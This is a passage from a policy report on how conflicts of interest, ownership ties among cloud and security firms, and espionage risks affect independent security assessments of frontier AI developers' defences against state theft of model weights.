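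### Whether strict rules would exclude the best firms

Defenders of looser rules argue that developers hire the best security firms, so barring suppliers from assessing their own clients would leave only less able assessors. That may be true, though a developer might also prefer a firm because it is agreeable. Excluding a skilled supplier does less harm if that supplier would have hidden much of what it found.

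In the earlier calculation, one team finds a way into a weak developer 60% of the time and the other 95%. If the weaker team is independent and reports everything, while the stronger one sells to the developer and hides more than about 37% of its successes, the stronger team will expose fewer weak developers. The table uses the Gujarat rates of hiding and the same 20% starting chance that a developer is resistant.

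| Assessor | Finds a way into a weak developer | Hides its success | Exposes a weak developer | Chance that a developer with a pass is resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, independent | 60% | Never | 60% | 38% |
| Stronger, chosen and paid by the developer | 95% | 65% of the time | 33% | 27% |
| Stronger, under Gujarat's new system | 95% | 14% of the time | 82% | 58% |

The 65% is probably too high for security firms, because some of Gujarat's auditors never took measurements, and a well-known security firm has more reputation to lose. But the third row suggests a better approach than excluding suppliers. Gujarat got more honest reports from its existing auditors by changing who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work.

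Strict rules are also much easier to apply to some parts of an assessment than to others. Many firms can check passwords, logs and network settings, so a regulator could bar all of a developer's suppliers from that work and still have plenty of firms to choose from. It should reserve exceptions for the few people who know how states attack.

### Other ways to limit conflicts

Disclosure is the easiest place to start. Each assessor would publish its clients, its owners, the share of its income from each developer, and recent staff moves between it and the developers. This would expose the worst conflicts. But a reader who learned that an assessor got 30% of its income from OpenAI still wouldn't know how far to discount its verdict.

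A regulator could instead assign the assessor, so the developer couldn't shop for a lenient one. New York's DIGIT might do this if legislators gave it the power to commission security tests. Assessors often depend on a developer's goodwill for access to its future models, so they might soften their criticism even if somebody else paid them. Assignment would help with this too, and if the law required access, the developer couldn't withhold it from a critic.

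An assigned firm might still hope to sell to the developer afterwards. The regulator could ban such sales for two years, but the best firms might then refuse to take part. More of Gujarat's auditors wanted to join the new system than it had places for, partly because it paid well. But a security firm that expected to earn $2 million from advising a developer over those two years would be unlikely to give that up for the roughly $860,000 that a 14-week test might cost. The assessment fee would have to make up much of the difference.

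A public body could pay a fixed fee for each test from a common fund to which every large developer contributes. Brundage and colleagues also suggest payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in sensitive work, but they don't choose a payment model because there is little evidence on which works best. Insurers seem a poor choice here because many of their policies exclude state attacks. A common fund would take away the developer's control over the fee, though developers might lobby together to keep the fund small.

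Mixed teams could use conflicted experts without letting them give the verdict. An independent lead would sign the report, and a specialist who had recently worked for the developer would do only a defined technical task. Brundage and colleagues concede that the lead could become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. That danger is greatest with state tradecraft, because a lead who doesn't know how states attack can't tell when the specialist has left something out. Two specialists with ties to different developers could do the task separately and send their notes straight to the regulator. If only one mentioned a serious weakness, the regulator would know to ask about it.

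Another kind of mixed team combines a developer's own auditors with outside specialists. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that this arrangement exposes fewer secrets than handing the whole job to an outside firm, but may be less independent. Such a team could help a company's directors find problems that managers had missed. Its findings wouldn't be a good basis for a public verdict, because the developer would employ some of the team's members.

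The most promising combination is for a regulator to assign the assessing firms, for a common fund to pay them, and for their work to be rechecked often. The regulator could then bar firms from judging defences they had designed or staff they had trained, and allow smaller ties that they disclosed.

### Finding out how much assessors hide

A regulator could replace the invented figures of six, two and two with real ones by asking every firm that wants to assess developers to disclose its clients, income and owners. Firms could answer confidentially, and the regulator could publish only how many would qualify under strict rules and how many under looser ones. If eight of ten qualified under the strict rules, there would be little reason to relax them.

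Measuring how much conflicted firms hide would take an experiment. There are too few frontier developers to repeat the Gujarat study on them, but many ordinary companies buy penetration tests. Researchers could recruit several hundred that have to show their results to a regulator or a large customer, because a company that keeps its results to itself has less reason to want a lenient tester. A trusted employee at each company would plant the same five weaknesses. One group of companies would choose and pay their testers, a second would get randomly assigned testers, and a third would get randomly assigned testers who are paid from a common fund and whose work is rechecked. Comparing the second and third groups would help show whether random assignment alone is enough, which the Gujarat experiment couldn't do.

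The same testing firms would have to work in all three groups so that differences in skill didn't distort the result. If the firms reported nearly as many of the planted weaknesses when the customer chose the firm, disclosure would probably be enough for AI developers too. If they left out more than about a third, a regulator that couldn't change how developers choose and pay their assessors might do better with a less skilled firm that had nothing to sell.

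## Who owns the leading threat-intelligence firms

Test fees are small compared with the other financial ties between security firms and frontier developers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all track state hackers. They also own shares in Anthropic, OpenAI or both, rent computing power to those companies, and sell their own AI models.

Google bought much of its security expertise. In September 2022 it completed its $5.4 billion purchase of Mandiant, formerly FireEye, whose investigators had uncovered the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Its $32 billion purchase of Wiz, which finds weaknesses in customers' cloud systems, closed on 11 March 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon have their own threat-intelligence teams.

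Amazon and Google together owned nearly 30% of Anthropic after its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026), which takes their stakes from the final prospectus. None of their shares carries a vote, and Anthropic's founders keep control. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.6% by converting all the notes it holds. Microsoft was among seven companies that agreed to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the listing. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), so Microsoft committed under $6 billion, for less than 0.4% of the company.

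In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft puts its stake in OpenAI at about 25%. In February, Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, with $15 billion first and the rest once OpenAI met certain conditions.

| Company | Source of expertise | Ties to Google DeepMind | Ties to OpenAI | Ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mandiant, Wiz and its own teams | Owner | Rival; sells it cloud services | 13.4% stake worth about $147 billion (November 2026); cloud supplier; rival |
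| Microsoft | Its own teams | Rival | About 25% stake (June 2026); cloud supplier | Small stake; cloud supplier; rival |
| Amazon | Its own teams | Rival | $50 billion investment (announced February 2026); cloud supplier | 14.6% stake worth about $161 billion (November 2026); main cloud supplier; rival |
| CrowdStrike | Its own teams | Supplies software to Mandiant | No known stake | Receives restricted models |
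| Palo Alto Networks | Its Unit 42 team | Large customer of Google's cloud | No known stake | Receives restricted models |
| Cisco | Its Talos team | No known stake | No known stake | Invested in 2025; receives restricted models |

Each of the three cloud companies has a conflict with each of the three developers.

### Judging an owner or an investment

Google owns Mandiant, so a Mandiant team that examined Google DeepMind would be judging its own employer. If the team found that Chinese spies could reach the weights of Google's Gemini models, publishing that finding could cost Google far more than Mandiant earns.

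A shareholder has a similar problem. If a bad verdict cut Anthropic's value by 1%, Google's stake would lose about $1.5 billion, roughly 1,700 times the $860,000 that a 14-week test might cost. A 4% fall would cost Google more than it paid for Mandiant. Google can also make $30 billion of funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). A harsh report from Google's own staff could scare off customers, and the lost revenue could affect whether Anthropic received that money.

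Microsoft also depends on OpenAI for sales. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September, about 11% of its revenue. Some regulators would already worry about an auditor that earned that share of its revenue from one client.

These companies still have good reasons to want strong security, because a theft could reduce the value of their shares. Google would gain from finding a hole in Anthropic's defences and reporting it privately to the company, but its interest changes when it must report the hole to a regulator or the public. Mandiant could therefore be an excellent private tester of Anthropic but a poor choice to give the official verdict.

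### Judging a rival

If Mandiant examined OpenAI, Mandiant's owner, Google, might gain from a harsh verdict. OpenAI would also have to show a competitor's employees where it keeps its weights, how its training systems fit together and which defences it considers weakest. OpenAI would probably restrict what they saw, which would make them less likely to find a way in.

Google owns Wiz, whose software examines customers' cloud accounts and maps what is in them, including accounts with Google's competitors. CRN's *Google Closes $32B Wiz Acquisition* reports that Google has said it will keep supporting customers who use Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. That is enough for most companies, but a frontier developer competing with Gemini has more reason to ask who inside Google can see what Wiz finds in its accounts.

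Anthropic has acknowledged the general danger in its prospectus, Lichtenberg reports. The company warns that cloud providers may learn things about its operations that help their own competing products, and it calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

### Judging one's own cloud

A developer that rents computers controls only some of its defences. It decides which employees can log in and what its software may do. The cloud company controls the building, the machines, the software that keeps one customer's work apart from another's, and the administrators who maintain them.

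Customers' security can depend heavily on their cloud company. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read US officials' email. Better passwords would not have prevented this, because the weakness was in Microsoft's systems.

Anthropic called Amazon Web Services (AWS) its "primary cloud provider and training partner" in a May 2026 funding announcement published by the Singaporean state investor GIC (2026). An Amazon team that tested Anthropic's defences would therefore also be testing Amazon's. A serious flaw in Amazon's defences could affect thousands of other customers. It could also hurt sales of Amazon's Trainium chips, since Amazon cites large commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence of the chips' momentum. OpenAI's commitment covers two gigawatts of Trainium capacity (OpenAI, 2026).

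Long contracts make it harder for a developer to act on a finding that its cloud provider is insecure. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers. That averages nearly $17 billion a year for Google and $11 billion for Amazon. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion in total, which would leave roughly $38 billion for Microsoft. If an assessor concluded that one of these clouds could not resist a state attacker, Anthropic could move its weights elsewhere but would still owe the money.

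An independent assessor would still depend on the cloud companies. AWS lets customers attack their own systems on its cloud, but not the infrastructure underneath. A red team with Anthropic's full permission would still need Amazon's to test that infrastructure, and Amazon could refuse or limit the test. The same GIC announcement mentions capacity from Google and from SpaceX, which also develops frontier models, so a complete test of Anthropic might need the consent of three competitors. A regulator that wants to assess the whole system will need a law that covers cloud companies as well as developers.

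### CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are large, publicly traded security companies with no cloud company or frontier developer as a parent. Both investigate state hacking and do a lot of business with the cloud companies.

CrowdStrike had sold more than $1 billion of software through Amazon's online marketplace by late 2023. Google's investment arm led a $100 million funding round for CrowdStrike in 2015, and Mandiant has used its software to investigate break-ins since 2024. Palo Alto Networks expanded its partnership with Google Cloud in December 2025, and a source told Reuters that the company would pay Google close to $10 billion over several years. A bad verdict on Google DeepMind would put either firm's useful relationship with Google at risk, though Google is not the parent company of either.

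All three firms also depend on Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which money alone may not buy. Anthropic gave selected organisations access in April 2026 to this model, whose ability to exploit software flaws was well ahead of trend. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the three firms as launch partners, along with the three cloud companies, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations got access.

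Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of its models. Divided equally among about 51 organisations, that would be nearly $2 million each, more than twice the possible price of a 14-week test. Access probably matters more than the money, because a security firm without the best models may find fewer flaws than its competitors. That gives firms a reason not to offend the company that supplies the models. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier of a wider access programme, but it still decides who qualifies.

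Access to Anthropic's best hacking models also makes these firms better testers, so a regulator that excluded every firm with access would be left with worse-equipped testers. A simple remedy would be for Anthropic to promise not to cut off any assessor's access because of a verdict, and to let a regulator or an outside arbitrator handle disputes. Other developers that restrict their best hacking models could make the same promise.

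Developers also invest in security startups. In 2025 OpenAI's startup fund helped to lead a $43 million round in Adaptive Security, which imitates attackers who use AI to deceive a company's employees. That skill would be useful in testing a frontier developer, but Adaptive Security would be judging its own investor if it tested OpenAI, or its investor's rival if it tested Anthropic. Investment also flows from security vendors to developers, as when Cisco's venture arm invested in Anthropic the same year.

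### Findings that embarrassed an owner or partner

These companies do sometimes publish findings that are unwelcome to their owners or partners. In June 2025 Google's threat-intelligence group described hackers who persuaded employees by phone to give them access to customer databases run by the software company Salesforce. Two months later it added that the hackers had also got into one of Google's own Salesforce databases.

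In November 2024 Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 published details of two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's service for building and running AI models. Google had already fixed the flaws, which an attacker could have used to copy customers' customised models. This is the most relevant case because it concerned model theft and Google was already a business partner of Palo Alto Networks.

Microsoft's record is mixed. In November 2025 its investigators described malicious software that received its orders through an OpenAI service, but stressed that the hackers had misused a normal feature, not exploited a flaw. Microsoft handled the stolen signing key much worse. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation of the theft, then found no evidence for that explanation. A US government review board criticised the company for waiting until March 2024 to correct it publicly.

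The good examples show that an owner or partner doesn't suppress every finding, but they are little help in estimating how often it suppresses one, because findings that stayed private can't be counted. Most of the examples concerned a particular flaw or a break-in that was already over. None was a judgment that a company's defences would fail against a state. Such a judgment would be more damaging to publish, and the weaknesses behind it would be harder to fix quickly.

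The other argument for using these firms is that their size gives them sources of information that small independent firms lack. Microsoft has reported processing 100 trillion security signals a day. Amazon runs a large network of decoy systems that record what attackers try. A company that hosts a developer's models may also be the first to see a foreign intelligence service probing them.

A regulator could use what Google, Microsoft and Amazon know without accepting a verdict from any of them. Each company could write a briefing on how states are likely to attack a particular developer, and a separate team could carry out the attacks, as in the CBEST tests of banks. The companies' rivalry is a serious problem when one of them gives the verdict, but here it would give Microsoft and Google good reason to include any route through Amazon's cloud that Amazon left out.

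### How defence contracting handles foreign owners

The US government has long employed companies whose owners it doesn't fully trust. A contractor that wants to do classified work must report foreign ownership, control or influence, including any foreign person who owns 5% or more of any class of its shares or supplies 5% or more of its revenue. Under similar thresholds for AI assessors, non-voting shares and dominant customers would count. Google's and Amazon's stakes in Anthropic would both be well above the thresholds, as would Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI.

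A foreign tie doesn't automatically disqualify a contractor. The government chooses a remedy according to how much power the foreign owner has.

| Foreign owner's position | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| A minority stake too small to appoint a director | The board formally resolves to keep the owner away from classified information |
| A seat on the board, but no control | A security agreement limits the owner's influence and adds an approved outside director |
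| Control of the company | A stricter agreement lets the owner take part in management, but may restrict the company's access to the most sensitive secrets |
| Control, with access to the most sensitive secrets | Cleared American citizens with no earlier ties to the owner exercise its votes; the owner keeps the profits and a say in a few decisions, such as a sale |

BAE Systems' American business, which has a British parent, does highly sensitive defence work under a special agreement of this kind.

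Google could put a Mandiant assessment team under independent proxies in the same way. The proxies would hire and promote the testers and stop reports about OpenAI from reaching the rest of Google. Google could still send threat data to the team. This would be a good answer to OpenAI's fear of exposing its secrets to a competitor.

It would do less to reduce Mandiant's incentive to go easy on Google DeepMind or Anthropic, because Google would still own the business and be harmed by a bad verdict. The defence rules exist mainly to stop secrets from leaking to an owner, but an assessor's owner can benefit from a lenient report without seeing any secrets. The testers would at least have to sell their Google shares and wait a set period before taking another job at the company. Even then, it would be safer not to have them assess Google DeepMind at all.

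The Pentagon can also enforce its agreements by taking away a contractor's classified work. A state regulator would need a comparable threat, such as withdrawing accreditation, but Google might decide the assessment business was too small to be worth the trouble.

### Able firms without a known tie

A few companies that have investigated state hackers have no publicly known ownership tie to a frontier developer or a big cloud company. One is Volexity, a small American firm, which described in 2024 how Russian spies had reached a target by breaking into a nearby organisation and joining the target's Wi-Fi from there. Such experience would help a developer that protects its internet connections but overlooks attacks through its Wi-Fi from nearby buildings.

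ESET, a privately owned Slovak company, analysed Industroyer, the malicious software behind a 2016 power cut in Ukraine. An American developer might hesitate to let in a foreign firm, though Slovakia is a NATO member. The British company Sophos spent about five years fighting Chinese hackers attacking its firewalls, then published a long account. It bought the American incident-response firm Secureworks in 2025. The private-equity company Thoma Bravo owns Sophos, and a regulator would need to check the owner's other investments.

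Any of these firms could have a developer as a confidential client, and each could apply for access to restricted models. Their public record is mainly in investigating attacks, not in carrying out year-long ones. They would be most useful for choosing which routes to test and reviewing whether a red team had tried them properly. Recorded Future, a large threat-intelligence firm that Mastercard bought in 2024, is a harder case because it isn't owned by a developer but built its AI assistant on OpenAI's technology. If a regulator disqualified every firm that bought technology from a developer, it would soon have no firms to hire.

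## Whether assessors and regulators become espionage targets

Any assessor that examines a developer learns its weaknesses. If an assessor examined five developers, a foreign intelligence service that got into its files could plan attacks on all five. The assessor may also be easier to break into than any of the developers. Small specialists such as METR and Apollo Research would struggle to run the defences RAND recommends for SL4. A law requiring developers to accept assessment, though meant to prevent espionage, could therefore make it easier.

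### FireEye's tools and America's clearance files

FireEye, which exposed the SolarWinds campaign, was also an assessor, and the Russian spies behind the campaign took the tools its red team used to test customers. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, told Congress that FireEye discovered the intrusion after an employee's account registered a second phone to receive login codes in late November 2020 and the company established that the employee had not done it. By then the intruders had been in the network for "several months", according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*.

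The theft of FireEye's tools did little known harm. They contained no zero-days, and FireEye released more than 500 countermeasures. By February 2021 it had seen no evidence that anyone had used the tools. But Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* reports that the intruders mostly wanted intelligence on particular government customers. At first FireEye saw no sign that they had taken customer data, according to DW. A spy inside a firm that tests AI developers would probably also want the customer files most.

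A government assessor could lose more dangerous tools. North Korea and Russia used tools stolen from the NSA in attacks that cost more than $10 billion (Schneier, 2020, *FireEye Hacked*). One of them, NotPetya, crippled Merck. Under Nevo's plan for live-fire exercises, government teams would use zero-days against developers, so they would have to guard these exploits as carefully as their findings.

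The best-known theft of information about people was from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held the files from most federal clearance investigations. Hackers whom American officials linked to China got in by May 2014, copied the files that summer and stayed until the agency noticed in April 2015. They took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints and records on 21.5 million people. The clearance forms list debts, past drug use, foreign contacts and relatives abroad, which a recruiter of spies would otherwise have to discover one person at a time.

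### Two breached regulators

CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool is the closest precedent for a file of AI developers' weaknesses. Chemical plants used it to send the agency their vulnerability assessments and security plans. According to CISA (2024), an intruder had access to the tool from 23 to 26 January 2024. The agency found no evidence that data had been taken but warned that the intruder might have seen those documents. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the intruder exploited zero-days in remote-access software that CISA used.

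CISA's letter to the plants is dated 20 June, almost five months after the January incident, although The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* notes that its reporters had revealed it in March. A plant with an unrepaired weakness would have wanted to know straight away. Congress had failed to renew the programme's legal authority in July 2023, so at the time of the incident CISA was still storing records of the plants' weaknesses six months after it lost the power to inspect the plants.

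The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 American banks, had a much longer breach, lasting about 21 months from May 2023 to February 2025, according to S&P Global. The hackers used an administrator account to read the email of senior officials and others, and had access to roughly 150,000 messages, Fortune (2025) reports. Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, alerted the OCC, which shut the hackers out the next day. The OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' finances, and its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

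JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon paused electronic data sharing with their regulator, the OCC, after it was hacked, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks* adds that examiners working inside banks kept their access. A frontier developer that feared a leak could also limit what it shares with an assessor, who would then learn less.

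These cases show that assessors and regulators lose sensitive files, but the rate is unknown because nobody counts the ones that kept theirs safe. No one has publicly traced a later attack on a plant or a bank to either regulator's breach. That is only mildly reassuring, because a spy who used a stolen security plan would have no reason to reveal its source.

### The RUSI study

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined the risks of letting outside evaluators test AI models. They wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three online workshops between October and December 2025. They consulted 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. Google supported the project.

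Its main product is a matrix that rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to each of eight kinds of risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps, and "low" means it contributes little. The table shows part of the matrix.

| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Access that outlasts the job |
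|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to questions | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| The model's internals, to read | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| The model's internals, to change | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues found some risk in every kind of access. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, and querying the model and seeing test results as among the safest. But they still rated test results "high" for accidental exposure, because they can reveal known vulnerabilities and defences. An assessor of a developer's security would hold such results, along with details of the developer's computers and networks.

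The study did not measure how secure evaluators are, and it excluded government regulators. Most of its examples come from elsewhere in the industry. The most relevant is Meta's LLaMA, whose weights appeared on a public file-sharing network soon after Meta gave approved researchers access in February 2023. The study's ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Google's support for the study is also a reason for some caution, since developers can cite security risks to justify restricting outsiders' access.

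Hurel and colleagues recommend checking an evaluator's security before granting access, screening its staff, making its logins expire automatically and requiring it to destroy data afterwards. They make developers alone responsible for the technical controls, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for the contracts. This arrangement suits tests run on the developer's machines, but it does much less to protect a report that the evaluator writes on its own laptop.

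### What the state offices will hold

California and New York will receive confidential reports from several developers, but the reports required so far should contain little that a thief could use. California's law requires an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. New York's law closely follows California's. The regular risk summaries needn't describe a developer's defences, and developers keep the unredacted versions of their security frameworks.

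New York exempts developers' reports from its public records law, which keeps journalists from obtaining them but doesn't protect them from hackers. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The short deadline could lead a developer to attach unedited technical notes, so the state should tell developers to leave such notes out.

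A regulator rarely needs such notes. It could act on a report that testers had reached a research copy of the weights on 3 March, that the developer had closed the route by 17 March, and that a second team had confirmed the fix. A thief would learn almost nothing from this. Adding the server's name, the account the testers used and a network diagram would help a thief greatly but the regulator only slightly.

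State governments could soon hold more information about developers' security. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors. If those auditors had to file their full findings with the state, New York would have an archive like the one CISA had on chemical plants. States could also obtain developers' internal security reports through investigations and from whistleblowers.

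Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (September 2026) proposed that states share developers' confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would let states that received no report learn of dangers that can arise inside a company before it releases a model. It would also give spies more logins to steal. If each of ten state offices had an independent 3% chance a year of losing a login that opened every report, there would be about a 26% chance each year that at least one office would lose one (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

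Hackers already target systems shared by US state insurance regulators. In June 2026 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which those regulators run, confirmed a breach through a zero-day in Oracle software. According to SC Media's *NAIC confirms cyberattack after ShinyHunters claims 3.1TB data theft* (2026), the hacking group ShinyHunters began exploiting the flaw on 27 May, and the association detected the breach on 11 June, a day after Oracle released a fix. The association said the affected data included public financial reports, credit ratings and old technical logs, while the hackers claimed to have personal information too.

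One well-defended platform could still be safer than ten states emailing each other copies. Narayan's proposal is reasonable for the short reports the laws now require, especially if each state can open only the ones it needs, but the platform would be a poor place to keep full security audits.

The EU AI Office has a more immediate problem, because signatories to its Code send it descriptions of their security measures. *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the Commission, the Office's parent body, detected an AI-assisted attack in October 2026 that exposed the names and email addresses of people using a training website. This data is far less sensitive than a developer's security report, but attackers could use it to write convincing phishing emails.

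### Recruiting and deceiving assessors

A spy service that can't get into an assessor's files can target its staff instead. Mandia said that the intruders at FireEye went after "specific information and specific people", as if working from a list. Many of the people best qualified to assess resistance to state attackers once held security clearances, so China may have the application forms they filled in before 2015. Those forms can still identify relatives in China whom the government could threaten.

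Former intelligence officers have been recruited this way before. In 2017 a Chinese intelligence officer posing as a think-tank employee approached Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in debt, after first contact on LinkedIn. Mallory sold secrets and was sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2019. Hackers also target testers directly. Google reported in January 2021 that North Korean hackers had set up a fake research blog, befriended people who look for software flaws, and sent some of them a project file containing malware.

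Rules that protect independence can make assessors easier for foreign intelligence services to target. If assessors must publish their clients, careers and financial ties, a foreign service can use the disclosures to work out whom to approach and what each person knows. A regulator could publish the firms and their clients but keep individual testers' names confidential. This would reduce public scrutiny, but the regulator could still check the testers' ties itself.

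Suppose that 300 employees at each of five developers know its main weaknesses, and that 20 assessors know the weaknesses of all five. Assessors would then be only about 1.3% of the 1,520 people a spy could recruit, but recruiting one would be worth as much as recruiting an employee at every developer. Giving each developer its own team of assessors would remove that advantage. Testing five developers for eight months each year already takes three or four teams, so having five would not cost much more, though the extra veterans of state operations would be hard to find.

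### Keeping less

Defenders of assessment can reply that a spy can steal from an assessor only what the assessor has kept. Bank regulators drew this lesson from the OCC breach. In July 2026, three federal agencies announced that examiners would handle highly sensitive material differently, for example by reading it at the bank instead of copying it onto government systems (OCC, *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Handling of Highly Sensitive Information*, 2026). Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) explains that this material can include network diagrams and detailed penetration test results. The agencies also promised to tell banks about a serious breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents them (Federal Reserve, 2026).

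Assessors of AI developers could work the same way, on the developer's premises and machines. This would also help small assessors. An assessor that holds details of an SL4 system should itself meet SL4, which METR or Apollo Research could hardly afford. If its team left everything at the developer's site, the developer's security would protect those details, though the assessor would still need to protect its own staff and laptops.

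The regulator would then keep only the verdict, the severity of each problem and the deadline for fixing it. Bank trade groups want similar limits, including summaries instead of raw data and access for fewer examiners, according to ICBA. They argue in SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) that a firm can see little of how others protect its data after it leaves the firm.

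Leaving the evidence with the developer creates a different risk, because the developer might alter or lose it before a court case. The regulator can detect alteration by keeping a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full report. Changing even one word would change the code, and someone who stole the code could not reconstruct the report from it. A law could treat a missing report as a violation in itself.

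### Measuring the total risk

Assessment helps overall only if it prevents more thefts than it makes possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have a 10% chance a year of having their weights stolen, and that fixing what an assessor finds cuts this to 7.5%. The expected number of thefts falls from 0.5 a year to 0.375. If the assessor has a 10% chance a year of being breached, a breach would have to add 25 percentage points to every developer's risk to cancel the benefit (0.1 × 5 × 0.25 = 0.125). If that chance were 40%, about six points would be enough.

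Researchers could estimate the most uncertain of these numbers, the value of a stolen report, by having two equally skilled red teams attack the same developer. One team would get last year's assessment and the other would not. If the team with the assessment didn't reach the weights more often or sooner than the other, the developer had probably fixed the important weaknesses in it, and old reports would be fairly safe to keep. Researchers would need to repeat the test at several developers, because one result could be luck.

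A national cyber agency could run test attacks on assessors and regulators to estimate the chance of a breach. It could also plant a description of a false weakness in each organisation's files, pointing to a decoy server that the developer monitors. If someone tried to exploit the weakness, the developer would know that somebody had read the file, perhaps long before the assessor noticed. The absence of such attempts would be only weak evidence that the files were secure, since a careful spy might recognise the decoy or wait.

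The benefit can also be measured roughly. A fresh team could attack a developer's systems before and after the developer made the repairs an assessor recommended, and record how much longer the second attack took. If the repairs added months and a stolen report saved an attacker only days, assessment would be worth the risk even if the assessor were imperfectly protected. If developers left most of the findings unrepaired, the assessor's reports would mainly help attackers who stole them, and the regulator should require repairs before ordering another assessment.
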